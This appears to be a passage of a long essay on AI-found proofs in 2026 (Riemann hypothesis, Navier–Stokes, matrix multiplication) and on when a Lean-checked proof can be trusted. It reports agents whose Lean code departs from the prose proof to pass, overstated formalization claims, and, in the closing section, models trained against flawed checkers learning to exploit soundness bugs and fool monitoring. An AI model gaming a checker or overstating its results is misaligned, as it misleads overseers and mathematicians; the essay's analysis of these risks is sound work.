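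With k colours, it is always possible to join 2ᵏ points without making a one-colour triangle. One way is to label each point with a different string of k zeros and ones, and colour the line between two points according to the first position where their strings differ. A one-colour triangle would need three strings that all differ from each other in the same position, which is impossible with only two digits. Mathematicians knew colourings that allowed more points, but the number of points still grew exponentially, like cᵏ for some constant c. The model found colourings for which the number of points eventually exceeds cᵏ for every c.

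According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each one in Lean as the last step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve main theorems in the Lean files, because some of the ten results consist of more than one. The written proofs take up 249 pages. The files label the formal statements "agent-reviewed", which means an AI agent had compared them with the manuscripts by the time of release.

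OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at its Sol model's prices. OpenAI's wording makes this the total for all the problems, although the programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes it as the price of each one. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The search was cheap on either reading of the price, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it depended on Lean.

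### Two thirds of the zeros of the zeta function

Nine days later Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The points where it equals zero determine how the primes are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2, which places them on a single vertical line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

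Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how this came about. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner then told it to try again. For a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's arguments, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Two of the copies developed the key ideas, and 30 tried to find new ones and failed. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, which would cost less than $800 at $25 per million.

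The central argument is short. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, considers a long stretch of the strip that contains N zeros, and builds a matrix from them. A classical formula connects zeros with primes, so two facts about the matrix follow from what mathematicians already know about primes. Its eigenvalues add up to about N, and their squares add up to about 4N/3. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), at least

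N² / (4N/3) = 3N/4

of the eigenvalues must then be positive.

Now let s be the number of different zeros on the line. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and p is the number of different pairs. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each *pair* off the line. This gives two conditions:

s + p ≥ 3N/4 and s + 2p ≤ N.

Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives s ≥ N/2, so at least half the zeros are on the line, which already beats 41.6%. Another copy of Claude then found a sharper inequality that accounts for the sizes of the eigenvalues, which raised the proportion from one half to two thirds. A better choice of test functions added the last fraction of a percentage point.

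The agent that made the first discovery was trying to find an upper limit on the number of negative eigenvalues. Its method gave no useful limit, but counting the positive eigenvalues did give a useful result. The coordinating model did not accept the result and sent the argument to three reviewers, who each looked for a particular kind of mistake without seeing the others' reports. One reviewer applied the argument to functions that resemble the zeta function but are known to have zeros off the critical line. The argument would have been wrong if it had put too many of their zeros on the line, but it did not. Another agent proved a key step again, given only its statement.

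After ten such reviews, the model concluded that the result was probably true and needed a human expert. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, read the paper. Meanwhile, Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, completed a Lean version. They had to add two standard linear algebra theorems that Mathlib lacked.

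Claude notes that the paper's proofs do not use the Lean version as a step. During the search, numerical experiments and reviews in plain English served in place of Lean, and they were enough because the argument is short and relies heavily on published work. Agents also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result, which had not been done in October 2025.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

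The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements settles the official problem. Statements A and B are that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, and C and D are that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of C and D.

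The strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force. The construction starts with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple that makes it more violent near the moment of breakdown. If the ripple almost satisfies the equation by itself, it needs very little extra force. The construction then adds finer and finer ripples forever. For example, if each ripple raises the top speed by 1 and the extra forces have sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the speed grows without limit but the total force never exceeds 1.

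The hard part is keeping the total force smooth. At the same height, a ripple that varies a thousand times as fast has a slope a thousand times as steep, and that slope changes a million times as fast. So as the extra forces vary faster, they must shrink faster than any power of that speed grows. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made the method work with a rough force for the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

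Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent most of a year on the next step with the help of several language models. In mid-August they obtained a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster calls the first version that a model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two verified the proof in Lean on 22 August and then worked around the clock to understand it. They held back a result on a variant of Navier–Stokes because they had not finished verifying it in Lean. Lean helped them decide which of the models' arguments were worth weeks of study.

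OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 of them first settled the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes, gave the agents the Euler proof, and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

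Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 more hours putting the proof into Lean. The agents could run code, so some of them may have used Lean earlier, but OpenAI mentions it only for this last stage. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at customer prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million, which fits an estimate of several million dollars by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck.

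The two groups disagree about how independent OpenAI's proof was. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck answered that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. The magazine reports that the model's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Rerunning the Lean files would not settle how independent the proof was.

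A Lean proof may not confirm the written proof it accompanies. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its prose proof. The Lean version still proves the theorem. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster produced a proof, also with a Lean version, that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down without any outside force.

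### Hundreds of results in October

OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, and counts of them differ. Leech and colleagues count 722 papers on 372 open problems, while Quanta Magazine counted 377 results. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, and the model had settled special cases of another 27%.

This time OpenAI also gave the number of attempts. Its unreleased model had tried about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). That works out to full or partial results on about 9% of them, and full solutions on about 6%. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), so people contributed little beyond choosing the problem.

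According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000 each, including the failures.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied about 156 of the 372 results (42%). OpenAI planned to add more as it obtained them, so it clearly did not require a finished Lean proof before releasing a result. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, an error rate of about 5%, though readers had had only four days to find mistakes. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for frontier research. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

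An unnoticed mistake does more harm when new results depend on each other. One of the papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this is true for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions was still open. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A reader who checks only those 62 pages therefore can't be sure the theorem is true.

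Another paper proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the 199-page proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the paper rules out a quarter of that range. It follows that the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8), which the Riemann hypothesis would reduce to about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. The result came with a Lean proof. It did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

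### Matrix multiplication

The October release also contained a faster way to multiply matrices, the square grids of numbers used in most scientific computing and all modern AI. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly multiplies the work by 7 whenever n doubles, so the total grows like n^2.81 (2^2.81 is about 7). Decades of research reduced the exponent to just above 2.37, and many people expected it to reach 2.

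OpenAI's model lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. People soon checked this without relying on Lean. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026), published on 27 October, explains the proof. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass proved the same bound independently.

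On 24 November OpenAI followed with a 111-page paper proving that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the paper came with a partial machine-checked proof. The Lean files cover the exponent but not the paper's further claim about Boolean circuits.

A checker is more valuable for this second half, the lower bound. People can confirm the upper bound by studying an algorithm and looking for a simpler one, but the lower bound rules out every possible algorithm that would beat it, and it contradicts what many specialists believed. Go Check Yourself, an outside group, rebuilt the 592-module Lean proof and confirmed it with two separate checkers, as described in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). As with its October results, OpenAI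 has not said whether the model used Lean while searching for the argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found together with Claude. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, when he expected to need decades. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, ...

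Alpöge says that he and Claude worked together for months and that he chose the direction. He wanted to adapt an old argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems.

Stepanov's method shows that a curve has few points by constructing a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but is zero several times over at each of those points. (For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2.) A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero m times over, there are at most d/m points. The bound improves as m grows, provided that the degree doesn't grow just as fast.

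For ordinary whole numbers, repeated zeros are the difficulty, because the usual test for one is to differentiate the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had a toy problem in which he could combine Stepanov's idea with a new one from Fourier analysis, but without repetition, as if m were 1. He had also recognized Stepanov's method, again without repetition, in one of OpenAI's published arguments. He looked for a setting similar to the toy problem that allowed larger values of m, and settled on theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. A chain of theta lifts could imitate a repeated zero, with each lift adding one repetition.

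Claude then proposed that, for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain should contain √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. He says there were tens of such moments, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. Parts of the proof use a kind of mathematics in which he says he has little expertise.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives a timeline of the work that runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November. Alpöge and Claude share credit for the idea. Alpöge supplied the analogy and the setting, and Claude supplied the length of the chain and much of the technical work that made it hold together.

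Alpöge also had Claude write the proof in prose. The draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He thought it would be inappropriate to publish it and released only the Lean version. That version has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and Maier adds that it has no comments to help a reader. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

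Alpöge does not present Lean as the source of any of the main ideas, but the dates suggest that it was more than a final check. If the agents had started writing Lean only when the argument was complete, in the middle of November, they would have had about four days and would have needed to write more than four million lines a day, over twice the pace of Axiom's classification project. They probably formalized some parts while others were still missing. In that case, Alpöge and Claude could have caught a mistake when a lemma failed in Lean, before they built on it.

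### Could anyone have found or accepted it without a checker?

Nobody could have accepted the original proof by reading it. A referee reading 20 pages of the prose draft every day would need 34 years. A hundred referees sharing the work could finish in about four months, but each would know only one per cent of the argument, so they could miss a mistake in how the parts fit together.

Even a very careful author makes too many mistakes for a proof of this length. Suppose that each page has a one-in-100,000 chance of containing a fatal error. A 100-page paper would then be sound with a probability of 99.9%. For 250,000 pages, the probability is

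(1 − 0.00001)^250,000 ≈ 0.08,

or 8%. This calculation treats the pages as independent and equally risky, which they aren't, but it shows why a standard of care that is good enough for an ordinary paper would not have been good enough here.

The same arithmetic applies to finding the proof. Claude's agents could rely on each other's reviews for the August result about zeta zeros because the core of the argument fitted on a page or two. In a chain of hundreds of thousands of lemmas, reviewers who miss one error in a thousand would let many through, and the agents would then build on false statements. A model might still have found the main ideas in prose, since these were Alpöge's analogy and Claude's suggestions, but it is hard to see how Alpöge and Claude could have known from prose alone that the ideas worked.

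A proof that appeared on the same day shows how people check proofs without Lean. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Torres recounts that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. So AI models can help find errors in a long prose proof quickly, but finding an error is easier than establishing that there are none. No number of such readings would have made Alpöge's proof as well established as it was after a day.

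The need for a checker also depends on how long the proof has to be. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of exactly the same statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the readable edition has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. The combinatorics textbook that Meta's agents formalized came to about 260 lines a page. At that very rough rate, the readable edition would be about 1,150 pages of prose, not much more than Masullo's draft. Human experts could referee that in a few years.

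The proof was much easier to shorten because it was already in Lean. Anyone who cuts a lemma from a prose proof has to work out what depended on it, but a Lean file stops compiling if something still needs the lemma. Sernau and his colleagues could delete almost all of the proof and still be certain of the result. Turning the proof into prose is slower. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, spent the first days writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages, and its proof of the hypothesis still depended on thirteen unproved assumptions.

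The Riemann hypothesis is therefore the best example so far of a major result that needed a proof checker, at least to appear in the form and at the speed it did. The proof that Alpöge and Claude had in November was of very little use without Lean, though a patient group might have reached a thousand-page proof by other means.

### The invariant subspace problem

The year's latest large result is at the opposite extreme. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which generalize matrices to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks but doesn't turn. In two or more dimensions, the line in that direction is a smaller space that the matrix maps into itself.

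An operator on an infinite-dimensional space may have no eigenvectors. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) maps some smaller closed space, other than zero, into itself. Claude's paper constructs one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The formal version makes acceptance faster and safer, but mathematicians would have accepted this proof without it, because a specialist can read its five pages in an afternoon, or in a week if they are very dense.

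The table compares the seven results. The third column covers only what the published accounts show about Lean, so it leaves out any part Lean may have played in training the models.

| Result | Where the idea came from | When Lean came in | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems (August) | OpenAI's internal Astra model | After the manuscripts | People at OpenAI who prepared the manuscripts |
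| 67.2% of zeta zeros (August) | Claude, building on published work | After the main idea, alongside human review | Claude's agents and four mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (September) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, with a strategy like that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | After the proof, for 17 hours | Experts began studying it after release |
| 372 open problems (October) | OpenAI's internal model, mostly from one prompt each | Complete proofs for 42% by release | Readers; 3 proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired |
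| Matrix exponent of 9/4 (October and November) | OpenAI's internal model | By release for the exact exponent; earlier use not disclosed | Shpilka and Pass for the upper bound |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge and Claude | Probably during the later work; the only published form | No complete prose proof to check |
| Invariant subspace problem (December) | Claude, which signed the paper | Not needed to check a five-page proof | Specialists can read the paper directly |

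## When can a proof that passes Lean be trusted?

Nobody could check the first published proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it, so confidence in it depends on what Lean's approval means. On 12 November 2026, eight days before the proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any Lean code that comes with a mathematical claim. He set them out in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

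1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work of compiling the code, comparing statements and rechecking the proof, but only somebody who knows the mathematics can confirm that a formal statement means what it should.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

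Buzzard's example is a mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks roughly like this in Lean:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

It seems to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because writing down a statement doesn't assert that it is true. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

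If Fermat's Last Theorem were stated incorrectly in Lean, anyone who tried to formalize Wiles's proof would discover the mistake. But an AI agent told to prove or disprove the statement could disprove it in a line or two, and a careless reader might then report that AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

Other mistakes leave a statement that Lean can prove. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example equivalent to defining n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such n exists, because every natural number is itself plus zero. But functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, and the one that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 without warning. If r is 1/(n + 1), Lean will prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although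 the text has not defined any number r.

A mathematician who reads Lean can usually check a short statement quickly. Checking is much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions the statement needs. According to the Xena Project, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem in algebraic geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups has a similar problem. The file with the main statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Axiom's side of the work, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that don't belong to any infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

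He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning doesn't catch every error, though, because the theorem would still be true if the list had an extra entry that isn't a simple group.

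Sometimes the Lean code that accompanies a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases (13%) among the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete.

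The worst reported case is ATLAS, Meta's library of 26 formalized textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues quote two Lean users who looked at parts of it. Meta reported that its agents had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find any without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. In algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the agents seemed to have proved only what was already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to test whether the translations were faithful. Two readers' comments aren't an audit of the whole library, but they show that compiling can be weak evidence of a faithful formalization, even for a library of 500,000 lines.

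Authors can make statements much easier to check. AI agents found and formalized the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026). A guide to the code links each numbered statement to its Lean version and lists any differences, such as a constant that is explicit in Lean but unspecified in the paper. The paper also identifies the results from other papers that Lean has not checked, and its author personally checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

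### Does the Lean proof match the prose?

Even if the formal statement is perfect, the written proof beside it may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a bad proof. The statement is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and the proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Somebody who saw only Lean's verdict might conclude that the original argument was sound.

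They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result uses m + 5, so it is slightly weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

The Lean proof still establishes the final theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who cites the lemma from the paper relies on an argument that Lean has not checked.

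These mismatches result from how agents formalize a proof. An agent usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that loop tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the agent can succeed only by departing from it. Someone could translate the finished Lean proof back into English for readers, but that translation would need checking too.

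Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. It would sometimes have to determine whether an object in the text exists, which can be harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). People who translate by hand face the same limit. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

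### Does the code compile?

Checking a large proof can take more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he saw it compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On his own computer, he had run the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

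Code that compiles today may also fail under a later version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release. Overstated claims were more common than technical failures. Although six kernels accepted the proofs in all 26 files, thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files prove.

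### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile and still prove something other than the advertised theorem. A definition may not mean what its name suggests, or the code may add an axiom that assumes the theorem. Nobody would reliably notice these problems by reading millions of lines of code.

Lean users can check that a proof establishes the intended theorem with a program called Comparator. One file, the challenge, contains the statement with "sorry" in place of a proof, and another, the solution, contains the full proof. According to Comparator's documentation, the user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the proof may use. The permitted axioms are normally Lean's three standard ones, which include a form of the axiom of choice. Comparator checks that the theorem is the same in both files and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, then has the kernel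 check the proof.

People therefore only have to read the challenge and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. In December 2025, Rute urged Lean users to test Comparator thoroughly before they needed it for a major claim, and to think seriously about how to state the target theorems.

### Does the proof rely on a kernel bug?

A soundness bug is a mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version. In 2026, however, AI models became very good at finding bugs in software, including Lean.

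On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

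Kumar's proof had no "sorry" in it, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. But the proof was invalid, as *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains. Lean's kernel left out a check on one part of certain complicated definitions, so it could accept an invalid expression. Nanoda did make that check, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had a different bug, since fixed, that the proof also exploited.

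Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short one on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program and not in the logic it implements. An ordinary Lean proof could not have triggered the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's code bypassed that stage. Lean's developers acknowledged in the release notes that Comparator gave no protection by itself because it used the same faulty kernel (Lean, 2026).

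The logic itself also has good support. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic, and how to translate that logic into set theory extended with certain very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also produce a contradiction in the extended set theory.

Kumar's proof could fool two kernels, and Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that adding a second kernel is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker found an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them also takes a lot of memory.

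Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura published some evidence against this view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. No one had tried to use these bugs to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson's observation about past cases may still be true. But it no longer gives much reason to expect a second kernel to fail whenever the first does.

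Independence matters, though. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because it copied the official treatment of these definitions.

A better protection is a kernel with a proof that it works. Joachim Breitner, who works for Lean's nonprofit, supervised Claude as it wrote such a kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a contradiction unless that set theory is inconsistent.

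This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could also make it go wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that this version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. Con-leche is fast enough for everyday use, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

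Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run them all with one command. The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in the Arena, so many more programs could now catch a false proof than in July.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

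Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6, and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement in a journal sixteen months before anyone proved it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

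Andrew Sutherland of MIT began running checks the day Alpöge released the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results, and the table lists the main ones.

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Recheck every file with Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
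| 19:05 | Check the complete proof with nanoda | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Check the complete proof with con-leche | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the five main theorems with the trusted statements | All match |
| About 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean | All accepted |

The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and its copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. Some checks needed a second try. lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Neither problem indicated an error in the mathematics.

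On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then and obtained the same exported proof. The kernels checked this export, which contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Two separate programs, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.

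Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's official kernel was still checking the complete 62-gigabyte export. But the same kernel had already accepted every file separately, and no check had rejected the proof. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero.

Maier also mentions a useful test of the statement. Volunteers combined the new proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

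e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where γ is about 0.577. Mathematicians already knew that this was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's statement had been too weak, the derivation would probably have failed. Robin's inequality is also much easier to read in Lean, since it doesn't mention the zeta function.

Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, had not yet recognized the proof as of 25 November.

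This was a favourable case for Lean, because the statement is short and uses only definitions that experts had already reviewed. Even if the same programs all approved a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, somebody would still have to read 5,600 lines of definitions.

### Could a model learn to fool the checker?

If people discover that a published proof relies on a bug, they can withdraw it. During training the damage is harder to undo, because a false proof that the checker accepts earns a reward and makes the model more likely to write others like it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that models trained against flawed checkers will learn to exploit the flaws. A model that could fool both Lean and a company's monitoring systems could probably fool many people too.

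As with a grading model, mistakes matter most when the model rarely succeeds. If a flawed checker accepted just one wrong attempt in 10,000, about half the rewarded proofs would still be false for a theorem that the model proves once in 10,000 attempts. (That error rate is invented, and for Lean with several kernels it should be far lower.)

GRPO could make the problem worse because it gives the most weight to a lone success among many attempts. If the theorem is far beyond the model's ability, that success is likely to be false.

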